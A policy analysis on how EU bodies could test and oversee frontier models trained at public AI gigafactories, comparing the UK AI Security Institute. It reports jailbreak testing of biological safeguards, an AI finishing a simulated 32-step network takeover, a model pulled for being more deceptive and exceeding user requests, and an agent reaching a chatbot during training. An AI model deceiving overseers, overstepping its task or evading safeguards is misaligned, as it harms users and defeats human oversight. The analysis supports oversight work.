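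According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), a German summary of a Heise report, the Commission is working on its own secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on what providers tell it. In September 2026 it gave no details about them. A secure environment would let the AI Office hold the weights of an unreleased model, which the law already allows it to demand. Until the office has one, it is probably safer for evaluators to work on the provider's machines, and a provider could fairly ask how the Commission would protect the weights.

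A publicly trained model should be easier for the AI Office to access than Mythos was, because EuroHPC could make access a condition of the free computing time. The ordinary procedure would then be a fallback.

### Computing time and the gigafactory timetable

The AI Office needs few chips to evaluate a company's closed model, because the provider has to supply access to a running copy. The implementing regulation lets the Commission set a minimum speed for that access, so that a provider can't slow the tests by giving evaluators too little computing power. The rules on evaluations don't give the office any chips of its own.

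It would need them for an open model, or for one whose developer had used up its public hours. A model of 660 billion parameters, the size that the Llama ratio gives for 10^26 FLOP, takes up about 1.3 terabytes in 16-bit numbers. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 17 chips, and three standard servers of eight chips would leave some room for the work itself. Running them day and night for four weeks takes

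24 × 24 × 28 ≈ 16,000 chip-hours

or about €32,000 at €2 an hour. The office could surely afford that. One copy can answer questions about chemistry well enough, but thousands of long tests with agents, or further training to remove the model's refusals, would need far more. The campaign on 1,000 chips described earlier would cost about €1.3 million, a seventh of the whole AI safety tender. For small tests, people and secure rooms are the scarcer resource. For big ones, the office would want a public supercomputer.

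The gigafactory rules don't cover model testing, and the Commission's rules on evaluations neither mention gigafactories nor reserve time on EuroHPC's machines. The reported reasons for hiring are the start of enforcement, the centralisation of supervision and the sandbox, none of which depends on when the gigafactories open.

The Commission may still have made an arrangement with EuroHPC in a budget or an internal plan. If it hasn't, it could make one under the access rules for security projects. Computing time on JUPITER would let the safety unit and its contractors practise evaluating large open-weight models from China or the United States well before a European developer trains one of the same size.

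## The UK AI Security Institute as a comparison

The UK already has much of what the AI Office is still building. Its AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests advanced models, many of them before release, for dangerous abilities. It opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it in February 2025 and told MPs that it dealt with risks such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and did not decide what counts as bias (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 24th February 2025*, 2025). The institute also studies loss of control and AI's influence on people, so its work covers the four risks that the Code of Practice requires every signatory to examine.

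### Money, staff and pay

The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and puts its budget at £66 million a year, roughly €75 million. The AI Office's entire multi-year tender for outside testing help is worth about an eighth of that annual budget. *AI oversight*, an opinion column in Mint, calls the institute the best-funded agency of its kind and gives its American counterpart's budget as $10 million a year.

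In October 2026 the British government announced an additional £120 million for the institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If the institute spends that over three years, its annual budget will rise by about 60%. The Budget also set aside £40 million for a separate National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security Magazine's *Budget comments* (2026).

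In 2025 the institute advertised technical jobs at between about £65,000 and £145,000 a year, much of it an allowance on top of the ordinary civil-service salary. Leading AI companies pay far more. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) nevertheless credits the institute with bringing top technical talent into government. The institute's chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and its interim director was the chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

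Salaries take up a fairly small part of the budget. If 100 technical staff each earned £145,000, their salaries would total £14.5 million a year, less than a quarter of the £66 million budget. The rest can pay for other staff, computing, contractors and research grants. A European evaluator modelled on the institute could therefore probably afford similar salaries, provided its staff rules allowed them.

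Even 100 people may be too few. In an earlier description of itself, the institute reported just over 30 technical staff, and it is still recruiting. In an advert that closed in August 2026, it told applicants that its cyber team would have to work faster and run more complex evaluations over the next twelve months.

### Computing time on Isambard-AI

The institute has priority access to the AI Research Resource, Britain's group of public AI supercomputers, and to the larger exascale machines the country plans to build. It values this equipment at more than £1.5 billion, but it shares the machines with other researchers, so the figure gives little idea of how much computing time the institute gets.

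The largest machine in the AI Research Resource is Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia chips of the same type as JUPITER's. They provide

5,448 × 24 × 365 ≈ 48 million chip-hours a year

A test campaign on 1,000 chips for four weeks, the example used earlier, would need 672,000 chip-hours, which is 1.4% of Isambard-AI's annual capacity, or about five days of the whole machine. At 35% utilisation, training a model with 10^25 FLOP would take the whole machine about two months, and 10^26 FLOP would take more than a year and a half. A state can therefore test models on a machine much too small to train them in a reasonable time.

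Like the AI Office, the institute probably needs public chips mainly for open models and its own research. Priority access matters more for that work than the number of chips, because an evaluator with two weeks to finish can't wait in a queue behind other scientific users.

### Access by agreement

No law requires companies to give the institute access to their models. At a summit in Britain in November 2023, several leading developers agreed to give governments access to models before release, but in the spring of 2024 a committee of MPs found that the institute had been unable to test some of them. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that the committee wanted the next government to name the developers that had refused access.

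Access has improved since then. In May 2026 a minister told Parliament that the institute had engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, but "engaged with" does not necessarily mean that it tested the models. In January a member of Parliament had asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access to their models that Google DeepMind gave it to Gemini 3. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied in writing that the government does not give a running commentary on models being tested.

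Ministers told Parliament in October 2025 and again in April 2026 that the institute had tested over 30 models. Both answers may be correct, but outsiders can't tell from them which companies refused or how many models the institute tested between the two dates.

The best evidence of good access is what the institute publishes about particular models, and its results on Anthropic's Mythos are the clearest case.

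### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The institute has run cyber tests since 2023 and has had to make them harder several times. It began by questioning chatbots and moved on to capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden string of text. According to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at that level.

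These challenges test one skill at a time, while a real attacker has to combine many. The institute therefore built cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. One, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring it to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete them.

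Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. With the same number of attempts and the same token limit, the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Performance was still improving when the models ran out of tokens, so a patient attacker with a bigger budget would probably do better than the models did in this test.

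About a month later, the institute tested a later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model. It finished the range in six of ten attempts, according to the institute's post, quoted in ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. With only ten attempts per version, the increase from three to six could be luck. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still succeed at least three more times than the older one in nearly one of five such comparisons.

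Results on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system, also suggest that the model had improved. The April version had failed there, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part, so its failure was little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. The newer version was the first model to solve the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

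Neither range has active defenders, and neither penalises a model for setting off an alarm. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The institute is now building ranges with defences.

The computing cost of such a test is small. Ten attempts use at most a billion tokens, and each token costs about two FLOP per parameter. The size of Mythos isn't public, but for a model of 660 billion parameters, the size suggested earlier for a gigafactory run of 10^26 FLOP, the calculation is

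2 × 6.6 × 10^11 × 10^9 ≈ 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP

This is about one part in 75,000 of the training compute. Even if the chips reached only 5% of their peak speed, the ten attempts would take about 7,400 H100-hours, or €15,000 at €2 an hour. The scarce resource is people who can design a realistic network with 32 linked steps and then work out why a model failed at step 17.

### Testing the safeguards

The institute also tries to get around the safeguards that companies add to their models. In its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, it compared two models released six months apart. Its experts took about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the first model's biological safeguards and around seven hours to find one for the second's. A universal jailbreak is a method that defeats a model's refusals across many dangerous requests.

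Seven hours is not much time for a state evaluator, but the testers were specialists who already knew the methods. A new hire might need weeks, or might fail and wrongly conclude that the safeguards were sound. Experience is therefore a bigger constraint than headcount in this kind of test.

In 2026, the institute tested Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their launch. A peer told the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute had found ways around the safeguards of both models, including weaknesses that could let a user extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. This is a politician's summary, made in a question to a minister, and it does not say whether Anthropic fixed any of the weaknesses before the launch. The institute had no legal power to delay the release, and the peer wanted Parliament to give it statutory powers.

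### How long it took

The institute grew out of a taskforce that the government announced in April 2023 with £100 million in funding. Counting from then gives a fairer idea of its lead time than counting from its official opening.

| Date | Step | Months since April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | The taskforce becomes the AI Safety Institute | 7 |
| May 2024 | First published test results, on five unnamed models | 13 |
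| April 2026 | First model to finish the 32-step range | 36 |

The May 2024 tests were already useful. The institute found that some models could answer expert-level questions in chemistry and biology but solve only simple cyber challenges, and that basic jailbreaks worked on all five models tested. The institute took about a year to reach that stage, with funding from the start and strong political support.

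Building tests that could measure a complete attack took much longer, partly because they would have been of little use for the models of 2024. The institute's progress therefore doesn't show that a new evaluator needs three years. A new evaluator can also reuse many of the institute's tools, because it publishes them, including Inspect, its software for running evaluations.

Harder tests also become outdated quickly. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the institute has estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI can complete on its own was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 in under five. If that length doubles every five months, it will grow about fivefold during the construction of a test that takes a year to build.

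This is less of a problem for a model trained at a European gigafactory, which would probably be a year or more behind the frontier. Tests that are now too easy for the strongest models might be about the right difficulty for it. The evaluators would need to keep the old tests working and out of the model's training data.

The institute's scarcest resource was at first access to unreleased models, which it lacked in some cases even after it had money and staff. Now it seems to be skilled people, although access to models remains insecure. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee attributes the institute's success to voluntary cooperation and access to talent, and says that both need protecting. None of the ten gaps the committee finds in British safeguards concerns computing time.

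### Where the comparison fails

Unlike the institute, the AI Office can legally demand access to a model and fine a provider that refuses. Yet the institute was the first European evaluator to get access to Mythos. It had a working relationship with Anthropic and people ready to run the tests, and it published its results in April 2026. The Commission was still asking for access in May, three months before its powers began. A legal right shortens the negotiation, but the AI Office still needs people ready to run the tests.

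British politicians disagree about whether to copy the European approach. A parliamentary committee wants a new regulator, separate from the institute, that could require independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training and block a release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Ministers have so far kept to voluntary testing. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

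The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that the AI Security Institute should not become a regulator, because that would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body. The EU's AI Office both tests models and regulates them. The concern is reasonable for information that no law requires a company to share, such as early research results or doubts among its own staff. It is weaker for access to the model, which a company must give the AI Office anyway. The Commission could reduce the problem by leaving more of the testing to ENISA and outside contractors.

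A more important difference for gigafactories is who paid for the model. The British government has no stake in Mythos, so a bad test result would not harm it, though the institute depends on Anthropic's goodwill and may be reluctant to embarrass the company. The Commission would face a different pressure if it tested a model that it had promoted as Europe's answer to American AI and had helped to fund by buying computing time. It could easily get early access to the model, but it would also have a motive to find it safe.

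Britain may soon face the same conflict. Its 2026 Budget added £140 million to the Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in British AI companies, so the institute could have to test a model from a company the state partly owns.

Anthropic can still restrict Mythos if a later test finds a new problem, but a retest a month after release, like the one in May, would come too late to restrict a European model with published weights.

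The institute's experts do not claim that testing makes models safe. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they wrote to Burnham that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries, and the AI Office could use that offer to train its own testers on existing models without waiting for a European one.

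## What would have to be ready, and by when

European evaluators' time to prepare depends on when the first gigafactory opens, and the tender sets only the latest date for that. When the call opened, the Commission expected to make its awards by early 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. It still does, although EuroHPC has since extended the deadline for bids by seven weeks for the large sites and by twelve for the medium-sized ones. That leaves less time to assess the bids unless the awards are delayed too.

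### The earliest dates for a run of 10^26 FLOP

If EuroHPC signs the contracts on 30 June 2027 and each consortium takes the full 18 months to build, the sites would open at the beginning of January 2029. If the phase 2 money arrives then and installing the remaining chips takes the full 12 months, the sites would reach full size in January 2030. The table adds the running times at 35% utilisation to those dates. Its last column assumes that a public developer has 34% of the chips, the most the public is likely to get.

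| Site | Chips available from | Run on every chip ends | Run on the public share ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lot 2, phase 1 | January 2029 | March 2029 | September 2029 |
| Lot 1, phase 1 | January 2029 | May 2029 | January 2030 |
| Lot 2, phase 2 | January 2030 | February 2030 | April 2030 |
| Lot 1, phase 2 | January 2030 | February 2030 | May 2030 |

JUPITER is already operating. If its owners gave one developer the use of every chip starting in January 2027, which is very unlikely, a training run of 10^26 FLOP could finish that May. With a tenth of the chips, the same run would last until the autumn of 2030, later than any date in the table.

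The gigafactories' small opening size gives evaluators less extra time than it seems to. A large site could finish such a training run on its first 40,000 chips about ten months before it reached full size. September 2029 is a reasonable date to plan for with a publicly trained model. If high prices cut the public share to 11%, the run would last until early 2031 unless EuroHPC pooled hours from several sites.

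Some sites may open sooner, because 18 months is a maximum. A large-site consortium that signed at the end of March 2027 and opened a year later could finish a run on the whole machine in June 2028. České Radiokomunikace, one of the medium-sized bidders, already has a data centre under construction. If it signed in mid-2027 and opened a year later, it could finish a run on its whole machine in November 2028.

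Delays are more likely, given the record so far. Each month's delay in signing pushes every later date back a month. If contracts are signed on the last day of 2027, sites could open as late as mid-2029, and a training run using an entire large site would then end in September 2029. Signing after that could put at risk the €1 billion in firm funding from the current EU budget.

A delay gives evaluators more time but also makes their job harder. If the compute needed for a given result keeps halving about every eight months, 10^26 FLOP used six months later will achieve as much as 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP would have on the original date.

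### Counting back from the first run

A public developer has to win computing hours in a competition before it can use them. The Frontier AI Grand Challenge took four months from launch to the choice of a winner. For a run to start in January 2029, a competition of similar length would have to open by the end of August 2028. EuroHPC would therefore need to settle its conditions on testing by that summer.

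The gigafactory contract terms are more urgent, because EuroHPC can correct them for all bidders at once only until the deadlines of 30 December 2026 for large sites and 4 February 2027 for medium-sized ones. It could add a clause letting evaluators work on site, or one letting the operator tell the AI Office about a very large booking.

Hiring staff for oversight may take as long as building a gigafactory. Tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* reports that the AI Office's safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. That is about as long as the 18 months a consortium has to open a gigafactory. The British taskforce took 13 months to publish its first test results. At that pace, a new European evaluator would have to start by the end of 2027 to have basic tests ready in January 2029.

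### Why testing can't wait for the release

Most of the trouble at the leading American companies in 2026 came before release, while they were training and testing their models. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it tested its safeguards at a smaller scale, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In September, it stopped training and testing its most capable models to work on safety and security.

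InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), drawing on TechCrunch, links that stop to a series of incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, though it said the decision was independent of any safety incident. This is therefore weaker evidence of danger during training, but it shows that a company can postpone a very large run and keep operating.

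A European model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2029 may or may not be as capable as the models that caused trouble in 2026. The risk during training also depends on what the developer lets the model do. A model that practises using tools on a badly isolated machine might break into other systems, which a model that only reads text can't do.

There are also practical reasons to start early. Nobody can recall published weights, and overseers need records from training to answer some questions, such as whether the reward signals taught a model to hide what it was doing.

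Testing at the end is also too unreliable to be the only check. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to generalize results beyond the specific settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that researchers haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. A single test just before release would give the public funder false confidence. Several smaller tests, with a chance to stop after each, would at least limit the harm from a wrong result.

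### Safety cases before large runs continue

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* takes the idea from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about a system's risks. OpenAI concedes that safety cases for AI can't yet be as rigorous, and treats them as a goal.

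卜 describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The training team writes a case covering how it trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. Another member of the team then writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses in the case, and the training team must reply. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

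OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that by mid-November it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from one stage to the next.

EuroHPC could copy much of this for a publicly trained model, and the documents would cost very little. The vetoes are the weak part, because at OpenAI they all belong to people whose company wants the model. A European consortium racing to use its computing hours before they expired would be under similar pressure, so a public funder could ask for one veto to go to someone outside the consortium.

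OpenAI's proposal concerns reinforcement learning. The point between the main training and reinforcement learning is also a natural place to stop a European run, because the model is complete enough to test but has not yet had much training in acting on its own.

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits that a developer could pass only after showing that its safeguards were good enough, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). They would set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

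Perplexity would suit tests during training, because a developer can calculate it at any point with almost no extra computation. But according to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Those gains come largely from reinforcement learning, the stage that OpenAI worries about most. Developers of a European model could therefore use perplexity to decide when to run a test, but they would still need the test.

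### Evaluators inside the developer

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The AI Office calls this embedded evaluation. The European Commission's *Call for participants* defines it as giving qualified independent evaluators employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, is to place a team of six at OpenAI for four months. According to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the team gets unreleased models, training checkpoints, relevant training data and computing time for its own tests. It will examine, among other things, whether training gave the model reasons to work covertly against its developers.

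The main dispute is over publication. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The blogger welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

Citing people familiar with the talks, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from firms new to the work.

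Payment is another difficulty. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic will pay its first embedded evaluator, Accenture, directly, and that the two were already business partners. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

As a public funder, EuroHPC could avoid most of this by setting the evaluators' access and publication rights in the competition rules before anyone applied. Public money would pay the evaluators, but if it came through EuroHPC, they would be judging a project that EuroHPC had chosen. Paying them through the AI Office would make them a little more independent of EuroHPC.

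The AI Office will hold an online workshop on embedded evaluation in January 2027. It has asked experts what access evaluators should have, who might grade them and when a provider may delay publication. It has also published the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, a report on an earlier workshop. The answers would be in time for a 2028 competition if the office turned them into model terms within about 18 months.

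### Eight requirements and their status

The dates in this table assume a public run that starts in January 2029 on the first chips of a large site.

| What evaluators need | Ready by | Status in December 2026 | Who could create it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a planned run | autumn 2028 | Exists for the provider; missing for EuroHPC and site operators | EuroHPC, site operators |
| A risk plan before training | December 2028 | Partly exists; the Code lets it come after training starts | EuroHPC, in the competition rules |
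| Tests at intermediate checkpoints | January 2029 | Partly exists; the developer tests its own model | EuroHPC and the AI Office |
| Reserved computing time | January 2029 | Missing from the published rules | EuroHPC's governing board |
| Secure storage of weights | January 2029 | Partly exists; an AI Office facility is planned | The developer, the site, the Commission |
| Independent testers | end of 2028 | Contractors at work; an EU evaluator is planned for 2027 | The Commission |
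| Authority to halt a run | January 2029 | Missing outside the developer | EuroHPC, through its control of the hours |
| A decision on publishing the weights | rules by August 2028, decision in late 2029 | The developer decides | EuroHPC, in the competition rules |

Notifying the AI Office of a training run is the easiest part to arrange. EuroHPC will know the size of the run when it awards the computing hours, and sending the office a copy of the award letter would be enough. For commercial customers, the office still depends on the provider to notify it. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that, since the summer, people who work in technology companies have also been able to report illegal conduct to the Commission confidentially. Such a report might reveal a run that nobody had notified.

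Checkpoint tests are easier to fit into a slow training run than a fast one. A run on the public share of a large site's first chips takes 246 days, so it completes a quarter of its training about every two months. Evaluators could spend a week testing a saved copy of the model and report well before the next checkpoint. A run using all of a full-size site would reach a checkpoint every eight days, and each report would arrive just as the run reached the next one. Evaluators would then need automatic tests, or the developer would have to agree to wait.

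Secure storage depends partly on a gigafactory's business model. OpenAI now believes that developers should train frontier models without live internet access, and it cuts whole clusters off from the network. A gigafactory is a shared cloud site, so it can't cut off all its customers to protect one. The developer would need a separate block with its own network boundary. The tender's secure zones could provide this if the consortium built one large enough.

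The Commission was still unprepared for its own part of the task in May 2026. When journalists asked how it would protect a powerful model once it had access to one, its spokesman gave no specifics, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

The testers could rehearse on EUROPA's smaller model in 2027, when a mistake would probably be less serious than two years later. A rehearsal would also show whether EuroHPC, the AI Office and a consortium could agree on access within weeks.

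### Who could stop a run

The Commission can order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, but whether the AI Act covers a model still in training is disputed. EuroHPC controls the computing hours, so it could more simply award them in instalments and release each one only after the developer had passed a review. The tender already treats the consortia this way, since the later stages of their contracts depend on meeting their obligations in the earlier ones.

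A pause has a price, and someone has to agree in advance who pays it. A developer using 34% of a large site's first chips would hold 13,600 of them. A pause of two weeks, like OpenAI's in August, would leave idle

13,600 × 24 × 14 ≈ 4.6 million chip-hours

or about €9 million at the illustrative price of €2 an hour. A pause of six weeks, like Anthropic's, would use up 13.7 million hours, a sixth of what the whole run needs. A consortium that lost those hours would have a strong reason to dispute every alarm. EuroHPC could remove much of that incentive by promising to return the hours, and the site could sell some of the idle chips to customers with short jobs.

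Stopping quickly also takes staff. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Keeping one qualified person on duty day and night takes 168 hours of work a week, more than four full-time jobs before allowing for holidays and illness. A small consortium might share such a team with the site's operator, though the operator's staff would first need training in what to look for.

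### Who decides whether to publish the weights

OpenAI dropped its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September. Internal tests had found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went beyond what users had asked for, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A consortium that had promised to publish its model's weights might not be able to cancel the release.

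If EuroHPC followed the Frontier AI Grand Challenge and in 2028 required the weights to be published, it would commit to releasing them at least a year before anyone could test the model. The regulation doesn't require published weights, so EuroHPC could wait for the test results before deciding.

### How much computing time evaluation needs

No public body has published an estimate of the computing time needed to oversee a gigafactory run. The nearest sourced figure is from OpenAI, which estimates that its monitoring system adds 20% to the inference compute it monitors. The system checks the model's internal activity at every token and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators.

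The estimate below is for one run of 10^26 FLOP, which takes about 80 million chip-hours. All the inputs except the 20% are assumptions. The estimate assumes that half of the run is reinforcement learning and that all of that half is spent generating attempts, which overstates the compute needed for monitoring.

| Work | Assumption | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Tests at four checkpoints | 1,000 chips for a week each | 0.7 million |
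| Full assessment before release | 1,000 chips for four weeks | 0.7 million |
| Repeat after changes to safeguards | 1,000 chips for four weeks | 0.7 million |
| Extra training to draw out hidden abilities | 1% of the run | 0.8 million |
| Monitoring during reinforcement learning | 20% of 40 million hours | 8 million |
| Total | | about 11 million |

Tests account for only 2.8 million of these hours, or €5.6 million at €2 an hour. This allowance is fairly generous, because by the earlier estimate for a model of this size, a week on 1,000 chips would be enough for more than twenty sets of the ten simulated attacks that the British institute ran on Mythos. Monitoring costs nearly three times as much as all the tests, but the developer would need it anyway to know what its model was doing.

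A large site's first 40,000 chips supply about 1.75 billion hours over five years. If the public gets 34% of them, the whole programme takes 1.8% of the public access time, and the tests alone take 0.5%. If it gets only 11%, the figures rise to 5.6% and 1.5%. In the year of the run, a 34% share would give the public about 119 million hours. The run and its oversight would take 91 million of them, leaving roughly a quarter for everyone else. The training run causes nearly all of that shortage.

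Staff would cost less than chips. A team of six, the size of Apollo's team at OpenAI, would need eight person-years to spend four months on each of the Code's four compulsory risks. That work would cost about €1.3 million at the top salary the British institute advertised in 2025, or €6 million at the institute's total budget per technical employee, which also pays for computing and grants. Either figure is under 4% of the €160 million that the run's chip-hours would cost.

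### Proposals for a European evaluator

The most concrete plan is in the European Commission's *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, published on 7 July 2026, which includes a tender for an organisation that would evaluate AI models before their release. ECO's *Comissão Europeia vai criar estrutura para avaliar modelos de IA* (2026) reports that the Commission wants the organisation running in 2027, because most of the main external evaluators are based outside the EU.

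The new body would support the AI Office's regulatory work and also help companies meet their duties under the AI Act. Those two jobs are hard to combine, because an evaluator that has advised a developer will find it awkward to report that the advice failed.

The plan's timing suits the gigafactories, with a year or more to spare, but its scope may be too narrow. According to Mondaq's *EU Commission Publishes Cybersecurity And AI Action Plan*, the only subject the new evaluator must cover is cybersecurity. If the evaluator covered nothing else, tests of whether models help with biological weapons would still depend on the AI Office's contractors. Under the same plan, ENISA and the Joint Research Centre are to develop a secure testing platform by the end of 2026. The platform is meant to help organisations use AI for cyber defence, but it might also be a useful place to hold a model.

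The Commission gave no budget in its July announcement, and ECO was still waiting for more details when it published. Judging roughly by the cost of the British institute, an organisation half its size would cost about €37 million a year, or some €190 million over five years. That would be about 2% of the €10 billion of public money the gigafactories might receive, but nearly a tenth of the €2 billion available for phase 1 if the states only match the EU's contribution.

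Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories. Martino Lena mentions this idea in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). She agrees that access is necessary but thinks the proposal would leave out an important kind of evidence. Developers decide what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy, or shared list, of such choices that would make them visible without dictating them.

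Her idea would take almost no resources to try on a publicly trained model, because EuroHPC could put the list on the application form. Hungary's idea would need far more staff, and the AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a safety standards body by early 2027, thezvi reports. A European consortium could save work by adopting that body's standards, but it would then be following rules written by its largest competitors.

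### Whether this would burden public projects

Most European projects will never come near 10^26 FLOP, and their teams have little spare time. Bidders already complain about paperwork. Jan Kavalírek, who works on the Czech bid, told Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita* that Europe needs massive investment instead of waiting for more and more documents. He was talking about the tender, but a developer might well say the same of a testing plan, and could add that a commercial customer renting chips in the same gigafactory would face none of EuroHPC's extra conditions.

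The complaint would be justified if EuroHPC applied the same conditions to everyone, but a threshold would address most of it. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 8 million H100-hours, while EuroHPC's fast-lane route for companies is capped at 50,000. If the conditions began at, say, 5 million hours, a start-up adapting an existing model would not face them. That threshold would exempt EuroLLM's 2 million hours but cover EUROPA's award of roughly 8 million.

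Developers above the line could still have to do the same work twice. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, argues that Europe's testing and reporting requirements will spread only if they are standard and affordable, so that a regulator in one country can use an evaluator's results from another. By the same reasoning, EuroHPC should accept the documents that a developer writes for the AI Office and ask for a separate form only for information those documents lack.

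The objection is strongest against spending money early on an event that may not happen. If no public developer ever trains a model of this size, staff hired only to evaluate one would have nothing to do, and the computing hours reserved for them would be wasted. But the evaluators could meanwhile test the American and Chinese models that Europeans already use, and EuroHPC could return unused hours to the general pool each quarter. Rules that apply only above a threshold would take a few weeks to draft, and only that time would be lost if nobody crossed it. If EuroHPC has not written them by the summer of 2028, a developer that does cross the threshold will have its hours before anyone can attach a condition to them.
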